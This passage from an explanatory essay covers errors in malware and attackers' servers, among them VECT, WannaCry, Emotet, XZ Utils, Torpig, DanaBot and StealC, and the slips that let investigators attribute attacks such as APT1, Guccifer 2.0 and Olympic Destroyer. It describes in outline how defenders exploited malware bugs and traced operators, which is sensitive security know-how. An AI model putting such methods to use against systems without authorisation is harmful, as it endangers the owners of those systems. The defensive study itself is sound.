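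Despite the encryption error, the attackers can threaten to publish stolen data, so there may still be something to negotiate about. In VECT's ransom note, they also claim to have stolen databases and backups. RansomLook found nothing in its sample that could send data out of the network, so an affiliate would need a separate tool to steal it. The claim could also be a bluff. A victim therefore has more reason to find out what data, if any, left its network than to bargain over a decryptor.

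The extortionists lose too, though it is hard to say how much. VECT's affiliates break in and then have little to sell. The Hacker News reports that some paid $250 to join. Sophos' *Vect and TeamPCP partner for ransomware campaigns* reports that in early 2026 VECT claimed to have recruited 60 affiliates, attacked 154 organisations and received "tens of successful payments" within two months. Nobody has confirmed those numbers. VECT's partner TeamPCP had stolen login details on a large scale by tampering with popular software packages. After the flaw became public, TeamPCP announced that it had never used VECT's encryptor.

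VECT then seems to have stopped. As of late November 2026, Ransomware.live's *Vect*, a page on a site that tracks gangs, listed 25 victims, the last dated 15 April, and showed the group's leak site as offline. The dates don't fit well with publicity as the cause, because the last recorded victim came before the security company JUMPSEC's analysis. JUMPSEC built its sample with an affiliate key from a batch that VECT began sending out on 16 April. Affiliates may have discovered the problem themselves, or the group may have broken up for an unrelated reason.

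A gang's broken software could also hurt its competitors. In 2019, James McQuiggan of the security training company KnowBe4 predicted, in a comment on Ryuk, that people who know the encryption destroys their files will not pay (*News Insights*, Journal of Cyber Policy). If victims can't tell sound ransomware from defective ransomware, each publicised failure gives them a reason to lower their estimate of p for every gang.

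This makes it hard to say whether fewer errors of this kind would be better. A company with good backups can restore its files whether or not the ransomware works. A company that has no backups and would never pay loses little from the error, apart from the chance that police might one day seize the keys. The error most harms a company that has no backups and is willing to pay, because it would probably have recovered its files if the ransomware had worked. But its payment would also have helped finance attacks on others. Check Point warns that a corrected VECT, spread through the same network of affiliates, would be "significantly more dangerous", though it would be less destructive for such a company. Accidental wipers therefore reduce the margin from mistakes by the value of the data they destroy and increase it by the ransoms victims decide not to pay.

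Errors that destroy files also change the case for keeping a flaw secret. Secrecy protected the free recoveries in Rhysida's case, but with VECT there was no recovery method to protect, and silence would have let victims go on paying for files that no longer existed. Publication also warned VECT's developers, but Sophos reports that after JUMPSEC described the flaw, VECT replied on X that there was no problem.

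## Faults in malware and in the servers that control it

Even in ransomware, encryption is only part of the program. Malware also has to get onto a computer, stay unnoticed and, often, communicate with a control server. Faults in the code for these tasks have sometimes stopped the malware or made it easy to notice. Faults on the server side have let outsiders read an attacker's data or take the server's place. Exploiting a server-side fault can raise legal questions that using a decryptor does not, because the defender may have to access somebody else's computer.

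### Worms that spread too fast or stopped too soon

Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released one of the first internet worms on 2 November 1988. A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another. Morris meant his to spread unnoticed, so it checked each machine for an existing copy before installing itself. Administrators could have blocked it by making their machines appear to have a copy already, so Morris made the worm install itself one time in seven regardless. He badly underestimated how often it would reach the same machine. Copies piled up, computers slowed down or crashed, and administrators noticed within hours. Programmers at several universities analysed the worm and soon circulated fixes.

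The fault exposed the worm and also caused nearly all the damage, because Morris had not written the program to destroy files. The appeals court that upheld his conviction in 1991 estimated that dealing with the worm cost each site between $200 and more than $53,000. The usual figure of 6,000 infected machines, about a tenth of the internet at the time, is little better than a guess. If the worm had behaved as Morris intended, it would have cost the sites less and probably escaped notice for longer.

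WannaCry's developers made an error much more useful to defenders. In May 2017 their ransomware worm reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and forced British hospitals to cancel thousands of appointments. Before encrypting anything, WannaCry tried to contact a long, meaningless web address, and it shut down if it got an answer. Nobody owned the address until Marcus Hutchins, a British researcher, registered it a few hours into the outbreak. Hutchins wanted to count infected machines and learned only afterwards that he had stopped most new infections.

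WannaCry's developers have never explained the check. They may have meant it to detect analysts' test systems, which often answer requests to any address, or they may have wanted an off switch. Either way, anyone could use it against the worm by registering the address for about $10. The registration did not recover files that WannaCry had already encrypted or protect networks whose settings kept the worm from reaching the address.

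### Emotet's crash

Hutchins's discovery became public almost at once, but in 2020 defenders kept a similar one quiet for six months. It concerned Emotet, a widespread malicious program that arrived by email, stole the victim's messages and installed other criminals' malware as a paid service. Emotet's developers released a rewritten version in early February. Within about two days, James Quinn, an analyst at the security company Binary Defense, had a script that made the new version crash (Quinn 2020, *EmoCrash*).

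The new version of Emotet checked each computer for a record of an earlier installation and crashed if that record was malformed. Quinn's script planted a malformed record, which stopped Emotet from installing itself on clean computers and from contacting its control server on infected ones, according to Schneier on Security's *Vaccine for Emotet Malware*.

Binary Defense began sharing the script privately on 12 February, with strict instructions not to post it publicly. BornCity reports that Germany's federal and state authorities received it, along with companies that run critical infrastructure. In April Emotet's developers changed the way the program installed itself but left the old check in the code, so the script still caused a crash, now after installation but before Emotet could send out any data. The protection ended on 6 August, when another update removed the faulty code. According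 to Decipher's *EmoCrash exploit helped slow the spread of Emotet for months*, Quinn's colleague Randy Pargman thought the update was probably routine development and that the gang had never discovered the script.

Emotet was unusually quiet for most of the 182 days of protection that Quinn counts. Its operators stopped sending spam around 7 February, before Binary Defense had shared the script, and did not start again until 17 July, so the script was in use against Emotet's spam for less than three weeks. During the break, the operators kept updating the computers they already controlled, and Quinn says the script helped various organisations find and deal with infections. Binary Defense has not published an estimate of how many infections the script prevented. Emotet continued to operate until police in several countries seized its servers in January 2021.

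### The half-second delay in XZ Utils

The Morris worm was discovered because it slowed computers down, and in 2024 a much smaller delay exposed a far more patient attack through XZ Utils, a free compression program included in most versions of Linux. Someone using the name Jia Tan had contributed to the program since 2021 and gradually become one of the people in charge of it. That February and March, Jia Tan released two versions with a backdoor, hidden code that would have let whoever held a particular private key run commands on affected machines through SSH, the system administrators use to log in remotely.

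Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who helps develop the database PostgreSQL, was running speed tests when he noticed that SSH logins were using a surprising amount of processor time and taking about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He also remembered odd errors from a memory-checking tool a few weeks earlier. He traced both problems to XZ Utils and published a warning on 29 March. The affected versions had reached test editions of Debian, Fedora and other Linux systems, but hardly any of the stable editions that most servers run. Distributors withdrew those versions within days.

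The delay came from work that the backdoor did each time the login program started. Half a second might not matter much in an ordinary program, but the backdoor depended on nobody looking at it. Freund stressed how much luck the discovery had involved. People might have no reason to look for a similar backdoor without noticeable side effects, so the case gives little idea of how often such mistakes expose an attack.

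### Ten days in control of Torpig

A botnet is a network of infected computers, or bots, under one attacker's control. Torpig, a botnet that stole bank logins and card numbers, was advanced for its time. Its bots found their control server by calculating web addresses from the date, and all produced the same list in the same order. The operators usually did not register the addresses far in advance. *Analysis of a Botnet Takeover* (Stone-Gross, Cova and colleagues, 2011) describes how researchers at the University of California, Santa Barbara, worked out the calculation and registered addresses for the three weeks beginning on 25 January 2009. The bots then reported to the university's server instead of the criminals'.

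The team counted about 182,800 infected computers making contact over the next ten days, after excluding other researchers and curious visitors. These computers sent login details for 8,310 accounts at 410 financial institutions, along with 1,660 payment card numbers. The team valued the stolen data at between $83,000 and $8.3 million, using a published list of black-market prices. The range is wide because the list priced a single bank account at $10 to $1,000.

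The university's server looked like a criminal's from outside. The team had deliberately rented space from companies known for ignoring complaints, but on 31 January a complaint got the server's main address suspended. A second address kept the bots connected. The takeover ended on 4 February, when the operators sent out a new version of Torpig through Mebroot, the separate program that had installed it. They guarded Mebroot's servers more closely than Torpig's.

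Banks were able to secure the compromised accounts, and the police learned how the network operated. The takeover did little damage to the botnet, which had about 49,000 infected machines online at a typical moment during the takeover and roughly 50,000 nine months later. Several months after the takeover, the operators made Torpig's communications harder to imitate, though Stone-Gross and colleagues could not tell whether this was a response to their work.

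### Reading the attackers' own servers

DanaBot is a program for stealing passwords and committing bank fraud, and its developer began selling access to it in 2018. It infected over 300,000 devices and caused more than $50 million in damage, according to SecurityWeek. In June 2022 an update added filler to the messages between infected computers and the control server. The filler was supposed to be random, but each reply from the server could include up to 1,792 bytes of data from its memory. The leak lasted until early 2025. Zscaler's *DanaBleed* (2025) is named after Heartbleed, a similar flaw disclosed in 2014 in software used to secure websites.

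Nobody could choose which fragments leaked, but over nearly three years Zscaler and other researchers saw criminals' usernames and network addresses, the locations of hidden servers, private keys, part of the developer's list of changes, and victims' stolen passwords. In May 2025 police dismantled DanaBot's servers, and prosecutors indicted 16 people. The leak may have helped, but Zscaler does not claim that it did, and police have other ways of finding servers and suspects.

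StealC's developers sell a program that steals passwords and cookies, the data that keeps a browser logged in to a website. Their customers manage the stolen material through a web panel, whose code leaked in spring 2025. *UNO reverse card* (Novick, 2026) describes how researchers at the security company CyberArk found a flaw in the panel that let them steal the customers' own cookies and take over their sessions. One customer held more than 390,000 stolen passwords. Many of the victims had been looking on YouTube for pirated Adobe software.

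CyberArk concluded that this customer was probably one person working alone, and it got a rough idea of where that person was. Novick mentions no arrest and no help for the people whose passwords were on the server, so the published benefit is information about the operation.

Vangelis Stykas, chief technology officer of Atropos.ai, set out to find the control servers of over 100 ransomware and extortion groups. Simple flaws in the gangs' websites helped six companies, according to a TechCrunch report quoted by Dissent (2024) in *Security bugs in ransomware leak sites helped save six companies*. Two got their decryption keys without paying. The other four, all cryptocurrency companies, received warnings before the gang had begun encrypting their files, although the intruders were already inside and may have copied data. Everest, one of the gangs, had left default login details on its databases,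 according to SC Media's *Ransomware leak site bugs avert ransom demand payments*. The six companies are a small fraction of the thousands that such groups attack.

### Searching malware for bugs

Freund and Hutchins came across their discoveries while doing something else. Caballero, Poosankam and colleagues tested whether defenders could search for faults in malware systematically in *Input Generation via Decomposition and Re-Stitching* (2010). They examined four widespread malware families and found six bugs that someone on the network could have used to shut the malware down or take it over.

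The method builds on dynamic symbolic execution, which works out which inputs lead to which parts of a program. A tool runs the program on a sample message and records the conditions that made it behave as it did, for example that the first byte was 101. The tool then changes one condition and calculates a message that meets the new set. By repeating this, it can run parts of the program that ordinary messages never trigger. Encryption makes the calculation too hard, because each byte of the decrypted message may depend on many bytes of the encrypted one.

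The team temporarily left the decryption out of the analysis. The tool calculates a decrypted message that would reach new code, then encrypts it so that the malware will accept it. The malware itself often contains the encryption routine, since bots commonly use the same cipher for their replies, as Caballero Bayerri (2010) explains in the doctoral thesis *Grammar and Model Extraction for Security Applications using Dynamic Program Binary Analysis*. The tool then runs the malware on the complete message to confirm that the bug is real. The team did all this on an isolated computer that imitated the internet, so the malware could not attack anyone.

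The bugs had survived revisions of the malware for months and in some cases years. The developers were not necessarily careless, because a bug that only a specially made message can trigger does a criminal no harm until a defender sends one, and very few defenders were doing so. The six bugs found in four families also do not show how common such faults are, because the team picked prominent families and a search of this kind misses some bugs.

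Since 2021 the Malvuln project has catalogued security bugs in malware. *Exploring the connection between coding habits and cognitive styles in malware developers* (2026) found malware's code about as maintainable as ordinary software's. It suggests that defenders could disrupt some campaigns if the same kinds of bug keep recurring, and proposes looking for them with the automatic checkers that software companies run on their own source code. However, researchers seldom have the source code of malware, which limits the use of these checkers.

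### Law and ethics

Registering a web address that nobody owns doesn't involve breaking into a computer, but entering a criminal's server does. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, under which a jury convicted Morris, forbids access to a computer without authorisation and has no exception for private researchers who target criminals. Britain's Computer Misuse Act is similar. The ban is sensible because the server may belong to an innocent hosting company or another victim, and an outsider who breaks in could alert the gang or spoil the evidence in a police investigation.

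CyberArk ran code in StealC customers' browsers and took control of their sessions. Novick describes the research as defensive and educational, but that purpose does not by itself authorise the access. Since 2022 the US Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, which it defines partly as work meant to improve the safety of the type of product or service being studied, or of its users. CyberArk's research does not fit this definition neatly, because the company withheld details of the flaw so that StealC's developers could not fix it.

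The best argument for breaking into attackers' servers anyway is speed. The four cryptocurrency companies in Stykas's case needed a warning before the encryption began, and police operations can take years. DanaBot had been running for seven years when police shut it down. But police can do much more once they act. *Police Shut Down KillSec Ransomware, Identify Alleged Teen Leader* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that an international operation took control of the KillSec gang's website, secured at least 110 terabytes of stolen data and arrested three suspects. Researchers can also find hidden servers less intrusively. Cisco Talos' *De-anonymizing ransomware domains* describes doing so partly by comparing the gangs' security certificates and web pages with what is already indexed on the public internet.

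Criminals can also use private break-ins as a cover story. Ransom Busters approached victims as a recovery firm and claimed to have hacked ransomware panels, but the security company GuidePoint found that the people behind it were probably ransomware affiliates, TechRadar reported.

The Torpig researchers received other people's stolen data without breaking into a server, which raised the question of wiretapping. A lawyer told them that this might not count as a wiretap because the infected computers had sent the data to the researchers' server, so the researchers had not intercepted it on its way elsewhere. The lawyer also thought the collection was legal because the researchers intended to help the victims. This was one opinion under American law, and about 70% of the infected computers were in other countries. Stone-Gross and colleagues acknowledge that what is legal in one country may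 be illegal in another.

#### Changing victims' computers

Many security companies refuse to exploit bugs in malware because they might accidentally damage infected computers, according to the journalist Catalin Cimpanu, quoted in *For six months security researchers have secretly distributed an Emotet vaccine* (2020). Quinn's script largely avoided this problem because organisations chose to run it on their own machines. Nobody had asked the owners of computers infected with Torpig for permission. The researchers could have sent a command to uninstall the malware but decided against it. *Your Botnet is My Botnet*, by Stone-Gross, Cova and colleagues, explains that they would not even send the bots a blank list of target websites, because they could not predict the effect on a critical machine such as a hospital server.

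Leaving the malware in place also did harm, because the criminals regained control of all those computers. *Hitchhiking Vaccine*, a paper presented in 2025, proposes using malware's own update system to remove it from infected devices, after obtaining legal permission. Georgia Tech, where the tool originated, says it is 75% effective at removing botnets. German police did something similar after Emotet's servers were seized in 2021, using them to send an update that uninstalled the malware in April of that year. A court or police force can authorise such a step and take responsibility if something breaks, but that doesn't make it technically safer, and a hospital server could still fail.

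#### Victims' data and the cost of secrecy

In their Torpig study, Stone-Gross and colleagues made it a rule that their work should leave no user worse off and should benefit society. They encrypted the stolen data and eventually locked it in a safe. But they also ran a password-cracking program on 173,686 of the victims' passwords to test their strength, and recovered more than 40% in under 75 minutes. The research was useful and probably harmed nobody, but the victims had not agreed to it. The team sought approval from its university's ethics board only after realising that it was collecting personal information. The researchers wanted an outside body to oversee such experiments, though they doubted that ethics boards always have the technical knowledge to judge them.

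Whether researchers should keep such flaws secret is harder to settle. Publishing the DanaBot leak in 2022 would probably have ended it, and researchers would have lost their view of the operation. But while they kept quiet, victims' passwords kept leaking to anyone else who had noticed. The Emotet script reached government offices and large companies, but a small firm outside those circles had little chance of hearing about it. In Route Fifty, Bogdan Botezatu of the antivirus company Bitdefender objects to secret decryptors on similar grounds, arguing that attackers will find out about them by posing as victims, while most real victims never will. Emotet's operators apparently did not find out about the script in six months, so attackers do not always find out, but his point about victims is harder to dispute.

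## Slips that identified the people behind attacks

Emotet's developers fixed the fault in their program with an update. A careless login or a reused nickname is harder to undo, because the record is usually on somebody else's computer. Investigators have used such lapses to connect attacks with particular people and organisations. They have seldom relied on just one, and in at least one important case the apparent lapse was forged.

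### From a technical trace to a name

*Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) treats attribution as a gradual reduction of uncertainty, which can stop at any point between ignorance and proof. It divides the work into three layers. The technical layer covers how the intruders got in and what they did. The operational layer combines those findings with other information to describe the kind of operation and attacker. The strategic layer covers who was responsible and why. Uncertainty tends to grow from the technical layer to the strategic one, since a log may show how an intruder got in but rarely shows a motive.

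An investigation usually starts with technical traces. These may be single facts, such as a network address, values computed from data, such as a hash (a short fingerprint of a file), or habits, such as always approaching junior staff by email first. Some slips expose the attacker at this stage. Hector Monsegur, a leader of the hacking collective Anonymous, once joined an online chat without first connecting to Tor, a service that hides a user's network address. The FBI had access to the chat system and got his real address.

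Investigators then look for links to earlier operations, since attackers often reuse servers and code to save money and effort. In April 2025 South Korean police blamed North Korea for a wave of deceptive emails partly because the senders had reused servers from earlier North Korean attacks, according to Asia Business Daily. It also reports that in another case the police traced network addresses to a range that the North Korean espionage group Kimsuky had used in 2014, and noticed North Korean vocabulary. The strength of such a link depends on how rare the shared feature is. A popular hacking tool is weak evidence because thousands of criminals use it. Hardly anyone had the source code of Stuxnet, the program that sabotaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, so when researchers found parts of it in the spying program Duqu, they could be reasonably sure that the same people had written both.

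In 2014 Nathaniel Hartley, a researcher at the security company CrowdStrike, was studying an intruder who used the nickname "cpyy". Website registration data connected the nickname with the name Chen Ping. Hartley then found blogs and an online photo album with a folder called "office", which contained pictures of military hats and of a building. He located the building at the Shanghai headquarters of a Chinese army unit. Rid and Buchanan find this case convincing, but they report that other leading security companies were more sceptical of research into online personas.

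Finally, investigators have to make a judgement and say how sure they are. Rid and Buchanan recommend the careful wording that intelligence agencies use. Under US intelligence standards, "likely" means a probability of 55 to 80% and "almost certainly" means 95 to 99%. Confidence is a separate rating of how good the evidence is. When the security company Cyfirma said in November 2026 that it had high confidence in a link between a group of Korean-speaking hackers and the North Korean hacking group Lazarus, it was describing the strength of its evidence. The Korea Times' *N. Korea-linked hackers target 30 S. Korean servers* (2026) gives no probability.

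Investigators can also be wrong about who is behind an attack. Rid and Buchanan imagine Saudi officials who discover that Shia activists carried out an attack and assume, without enough evidence, that Iran ordered it. Having more kinds of evidence helps to catch such errors, and governments have more kinds than companies do. In the late 1990s, American investigators attributed a series of intrusions known as Moonlight Maze to Russia. They could draw on intercepted communications, human sources and overhead images of suspected buildings taken over time, which they checked for newly installed communications equipment.

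Most of the convincing evidence that Rid and Buchanan found in published cases came from operators who made a mistake or did not think about the traces they were leaving. Published cases probably overstate how much attribution depends on such slips, because a company can print an email address that an attacker carelessly left behind, but an intelligence agency will usually keep quiet about a phone it has tapped.

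### The nickname in APT1's malware

In February 2013 the American security company Mandiant accused the Chinese army's Unit 61398 of a long espionage campaign. Mandiant's *APT1* (2013) is named after the company's label for the group. APT stands for advanced persistent threat, a term for attackers who keep up a campaign for months or years. *Mandiant Exposes APT1* (Mcwhorter, 2013) reports 141 victims since 2006. Three years earlier, Mandiant had said only that the Chinese government might authorise such activity. It changed its assessment after hundreds of investigations, according to a passage reprinted in Lawfare's *Mandiant Report on "APT1"*.

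Mandiant identified three of APT1's operators. The best known used the nickname UglyGorilla. In 2004 UglyGorilla publicly asked a Chinese military professor whether China had a cyber army like America's, and the name started to appear on websites connected with APT1. Softpedia's *Hackers Working for Chinese Military* reports that in 2007 the name turned up inside malware, which its programmer had signed "Writed by UglyGorilla". In 2011 hackers published the membership list of Rootkit.com, a forum about techniques for hiding malware, which showed that UglyGorilla had signed up from a range of addresses that APT1 used.

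These slips gave Mandiant names, but they were much weaker evidence of the army unit's involvement, since a person with a nickname could be a freelancer. Mandiant linked the intruders to the unit through their location. It had seen them connect to their attack servers 1,905 times, over 97% of them from a Shanghai IP address and a computer set to simplified Chinese. The main networks they used served the district where Unit 61398 has its headquarters, and the unit was recruiting people with English and computer-security skills. Mandiant argued that the only alternative was another large, secret organisation doing the same work very close to the unit's headquarters.

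Jeffrey Carr, a security consultant, objected that Mandiant had not properly tested rival explanations. Millions of people live in that part of Shanghai, and China has more than one agency that spies. His objection became somewhat weaker in May 2014, when US prosecutors charged five officers of the unit, including Wang Dong, whom they identified as UglyGorilla. According to the indictment, the operators set their malware to check for instructions only during Shanghai working hours and turned their servers off at lunchtime, overnight and at weekends. Working hours are easy to fake, as Rid and Buchanan note, and the indictment contained less technical detail than Mandiant's report. It is useful as evidence mainly because a government with far wider sources had reached the same conclusion as Mandiant.

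### Park Jin Hyok's two sets of accounts

In September 2018 the US government made public a criminal complaint against Park Jin Hyok, a North Korean programmer. The U.S. Department of Justice's *North Korean Regime-Backed Programmer Charged in Conspiracy to Conduct Multiple Cyberattacks* describes Park as a member of a state-sponsored team behind the theft from Bangladesh's central bank and the WannaCry worm. The team also destroyed computers and leaked files at the film company Sony Pictures in 2014. If this is right, the same team misspelled "foundation" as "fandation" and left the web address in WannaCry unregistered.

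An FBI agent's affidavit in the complaint traces a chain of email and social media accounts from Park's ordinary job to the hackers. Park had worked in the Chinese city of Dalian for Chosun Expo, a North Korean company that wrote software for paying clients, and the company's messages to them included Park's real name, résumé and photograph. A set of accounts in the name of Kim Hyon Woo, which the FBI considers an alias, connected that job to the accounts that the hackers used to study their targets and send malicious emails.

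Investigators connected accounts under the alias Kim Hyon Woo with those of the company Chosun Expo because users of both sets had opened the same encrypted archive and logged in from the same network addresses. The two sets had also exchanged read receipts, and the company's accounts had the alias in their address books. The mistake was therefore a long habit of mixing paid work with secret work.

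None of these links would prove much alone, because colleagues also save one another's addresses and share an internet connection. Shared accounts make it harder to tell who was typing. The charge is conspiracy, so prosecutors would have to show that Park joined the scheme, but not that Park wrote any particular program. According to KTLA, the complaint makes clear that Park worked with others.

Investigators had much other evidence besides the accounts. They used about 100 search warrants covering roughly 1,000 accounts, and sent about 85 formal requests to foreign countries. They also compared malware from different attacks, in which private researchers had already found similarities. The defence company BAE noticed that malware from the Bangladesh theft contained the same file-erasing function as earlier North Korean malware, and Google researchers used shared code to connect WannaCry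 with Lazarus, as Recorded Future recounts. Shared code could connect the attacks with each other, but investigators needed the accounts to connect them with a particular man, whose photograph and résumé they had.

North Korea replied that Park did not exist. No court has tested the evidence, and the complaint presents only one side. Still, anyone trying to frame Park would have had to run dozens of accounts convincingly for years on American companies' servers, hoping that the FBI would eventually request the records.

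### Guccifer 2.0's reported missing VPN

In June 2016 CrowdStrike announced that Russian intelligence services had broken into the network of the US Democratic National Committee. A day later somebody calling himself Guccifer 2.0 claimed to have done it alone. He normally used a virtual private network (VPN), a service that shows websites its own address instead of the user's. The Parallax's *For want of a VPN, Guccifer 2.0 was lost* reports that researchers at ThreatConnect followed his trail that year to an address in France owned by a Russian-based VPN service, but could get no further.

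Ackerman and Poulsen (2018), in *‘Lone DNC Hacker’ Guccifer 2.0 Slipped Up*, reported that Guccifer 2.0 once failed to turn on the VPN, leaving a Moscow IP address in the logs of an American social media company. They reported that US investigators used this address to identify a particular officer of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. The article's account of the slip relies on one unnamed source, described as familiar with the investigation in a passage quoted in emptywheel's *The Daily Beast Guccifer Scoop and Those GRU Officers Sanctioned Last Week* (2018). Vice pointed out that nobody outside the investigation knew how the government had linked the address to the GRU. An IP address alone identifies only an internet connection, so investigators must have had other information about who was using it.

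In July 2018 a US grand jury indicted twelve GRU officers from two units. The indictment does not mention the login without a VPN, but it describes a different lapse. On 15 June 2016, between 4.19 and 4.56 pm Moscow time, somebody logged in to a server that one of the units managed and searched for English phrases including "worldwide known" and "think twice about", apparently to check the English in a draft. Just after 7 pm, Guccifer 2.0 published a first blog post containing those phrases.

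The officers' payments also connected Guccifer 2.0, supposedly an independent hacker, with the rest of the operation. According to the indictment, they used the same pool of bitcoin to buy a VPN account and to rent a server in Malaysia. The server hosted DCLeaks, a website that published other stolen emails, and somebody used the VPN account to log in to Guccifer 2.0's Twitter account.

The missing VPN is the best-known detail of the case, but the public evidence does not depend on it. The indictment does not disclose how investigators learned of the searches on the GRU's server, and outsiders cannot check them. Fortune (2018) noted that before the spring of 2018, US intelligence authorities had called Guccifer 2.0 a likely Russian operation but had offered little hard evidence in public. The indictment offers much more, although it is an accusation and none of the twelve defendants has stood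 trial.

### A forged clue at the Winter Olympics

On 9 February 2018, a program later named Olympic Destroyer disrupted computers at the opening of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. Researchers at the Russian security company Kaspersky soon found what looked like a strong clue to its makers in the part that wiped data. Many Windows programs contain a "Rich header", a hidden record of the tools used to build them. According to Kaspersky's research site, Securelist, the header in Olympic Destroyer exactly matched one in malware from Bluenoroff, a branch of Lazarus. Attackers seldom think about this header, so the match seemed to be a trace left by a careless programmer.

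Kaspersky initially concluded that Lazarus had attacked the Games. Its researchers changed their minds after working at one of the affected sites in South Korea, where the motive and several of the attackers' methods did not fit Lazarus. Kaspersky's *The Olympic False Flag* describes how they then checked the header by hand against the program it was supposed to describe. The two did not match, because somebody had copied the header from a Lazarus program. Someone in France had uploaded another version of the wiper to a malware-scanning service on the day of the ceremony, and that version supported this conclusion.

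Dark Reading's *Olympic Destroyer's 'False Flag' Changes the Game* quotes a researcher who put Kaspersky's confidence in the forgery at 100%. Kaspersky was much less sure of the culprit. In March 2018 it called the attribution an open question, though it noted that the attackers' choice of VPN and hosting companies resembled that of Sofacy, a Russian-speaking group. In October 2020, Britain and the United States blamed the GRU, and US prosecutors charged six officers of its Unit 74455, one of the two units in the Guccifer 2.0 indictment. The name Sofacy usually refers to the other unit, so the resemblance Kaspersky noted was to a different unit of the same agency.

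The forgery weakens some evidence from earlier cases more than the rest. Anyone with a copy of a Lazarus program can copy its header or reuse its code. Olympic Destroyer's file-wiping routine also resembled Bluenoroff's, and Securelist called this "no more than a weak link", yet a shared wiping function was one of the clues that tied the Bangladesh theft to North Korea. Recorded Future notes that researchers can measure the percentage of bytes that programs share but still need expertise to interpret it. A trail of logins on other companies' servers is much harder to forge, especially afterwards.

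Some clues remain ambiguous even when the culprit is fairly clear. One of the first documents that Guccifer 2.0 released had last been saved under the username Felix Edmundovich, written in Cyrillic. These are the first name and patronymic of Felix Dzerzhinsky, who founded the Soviet secret police. The name could be a slip, a private joke or a clue planted to make the Russian explanation look too obvious, and the indictment does not rely on it.

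### One workstation, two countries

Even an attacker's own computer may not settle who the attacker is. In June 2025 two pseudonymous hackers broke into a workstation and a rented server used by somebody who was attacking the South Korean government. *APT Down* (Saber and cyb0rg, 2025), which they published that August in the hacker magazine Phrack, calls the operator KIM and attributes the machines to a member of Kimsuky. Exposed files are also the main source of information about the developer of VoidLink, a malware toolkit, and about an intruder who attacked FortiGate firewalls.

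Several pieces of evidence suggested a link between KIM and Kimsuky. KIM's workstation was set to the Korean language and Korean time. It contained the configuration of a website that the security company AhnLab had linked to an earlier Kimsuky campaign. KIM had thousands of South Korean officials' digital certificates, which Kimsuky was known for stealing. KIM had also attacked familiar Kimsuky targets, including the Ministry of Unification, which deals with relations between the two Koreas.

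But the same files contained many signs of a Chinese operator. KIM translated Korean into simplified Chinese and did not work during the Dragon Boat Festival, a Chinese holiday that North Korea does not observe. KIM had also looked at government and military websites in Taiwan. Saber and cyb0rg cautiously concluded that KIM was Chinese and worked for both countries.

A clue only helps to choose between two suspects if it is more likely to appear with one than with the other. In symbols, if C stands for a Chinese operator and N for a North Korean one,

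odds of C over N after the clue = odds before × P(clue | C) / P(clue | N).

Saber and cyb0rg emphasised KIM's strict office hours, from about 9 to 5 Pyongyang time, or 8 to 4 in China. Office workers in either country could keep such hours, so the fraction is close to 1 and the clue is nearly useless. Intel 471 argues in *The Phrack leak* (2025) that regular hours slightly favour China, because North Korean hackers are known to work extremely long days to meet quotas. The language evidence is far stronger, because a North Korean would have little reason to translate Korean error messages into Chinese on a private machine.

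The evidence about KIM's language is strong, but KIM's employer remains uncertain and is the main point of disagreement. AhnLab's *Larva-25010* describes a Chinese speaker who knew no Korean, belonged to some kind of company and collaborated with Kimsuky. The Korean security firm S2W thought a direct connection with Kimsuky unlikely, because KIM's tools and habits differed from the group's. Michael Barnhart, of the security company DTEX, also thought KIM was a Chinese operator, and fairly junior. The Diplomat's *China Hacked South Korea’s Government, But Was It Really North Korea?* (2025) sets out four theories. KIM might work for China alone, for China and North Korea together, or for North Korea as a contractor, or might be a Chinese operator trying to incriminate North Korea. Barnhart doubted the contractor theory because Kimsuky is not so short of intelligence that it would have to hire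 outsiders.

Intel 471 judged that KIM "almost certainly" served a state's interests and that the state was slightly more likely to be China than North Korea. It gave "roughly even odds" that KIM was based in China but kept North Korean hours or used machines set to North Korean time.

The theory that KIM was framing North Korea is the weakest of the four. The evidence came from KIM's own machines, which KIM had no reason to expect investigators to see, as Intel 471 points out. Saber and cyb0rg wondered whether KIM had deliberately pointed a website at a network address already associated with Kimsuky. That would at least make sense as a deception, because anyone can look up which address a website points to. But KIM could equally have taken over an old web address that another group had abandoned, as attackers sometimes do.

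The Record's *North Korea-linked hackers target embassies in Seoul in new espionage campaign* reports a similar case that soon followed. The security company Trellix attributed attacks on at least 19 embassies and foreign ministries to Kimsuky, even though the hackers kept Chinese working hours and paused for Chinese national holidays. North Korean hackers often live in China, so a North Korean team based there could show the same pattern. Holidays are therefore weaker evidence of an operator's nationality than they first appear, and any judgment about KIM's nationality has to rely more on KIM's use of Chinese.

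### What naming the attackers achieved

Slips have led directly to arrests when the culprit lived within reach of the police. The FBI arrested Monsegur in New York. It also arrested the American who ran Silk Road, an illegal drug market. He had advertised the site under a username that he also used elsewhere to ask for technical help, giving an email address that contained his real name.

The officers charged in the Chinese and Russian cases have never appeared in an American court. Neither has Park, whom officials believed to be in North Korea, according to PBS NewsHour's *North Korean programmer charged in Sony hack, WannaCry attack* (2018). KTLA reported that a Justice Department official said the United States had not contacted North Korea about him. In South Korea, prosecutors and police suspended cases because they could not find the suspects, even though investigators had identified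 the groups, according to Asia Business Daily's *‘Suspect Unknown’... Difficult Investigation of North Korea-Originated Hacking*.

Governments can still penalize attackers from a distance. The FBI put Park on its list of most-wanted cyber criminals, and the US Treasury sanctioned Park and Chosun Expo, as SecurityWeek reported. Such measures make it riskier to travel or do business abroad, which matters more to a programmer with foreign clients than to an officer who never leaves the country. Seizing money can hurt an operation more directly. When prosecutors charged a member of another North Korean group over ransomware attacks on American hospitals, they also released an affidavit for seizing cryptocurrency, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *North Korean Government Hacker Charged for Involvement in Ransomware Attacks*.

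Publicity has sometimes interrupted attacks. After Mandiant's report, the activity it described stopped for 41 days and stayed below normal until nearly 160 days after publication. However, Mandiant also released 3,000 technical indicators that other defenders could use to detect the group, so the pause does not show that naming UglyGorilla had any effect. Rid and Buchanan describe two other espionage campaigns, Miniduke and Icefog, that disappeared after Kaspersky exposed them without naming even a suspected country. The operators of another campaign, NetTraveler, moved their servers to Hong Kong and continued.

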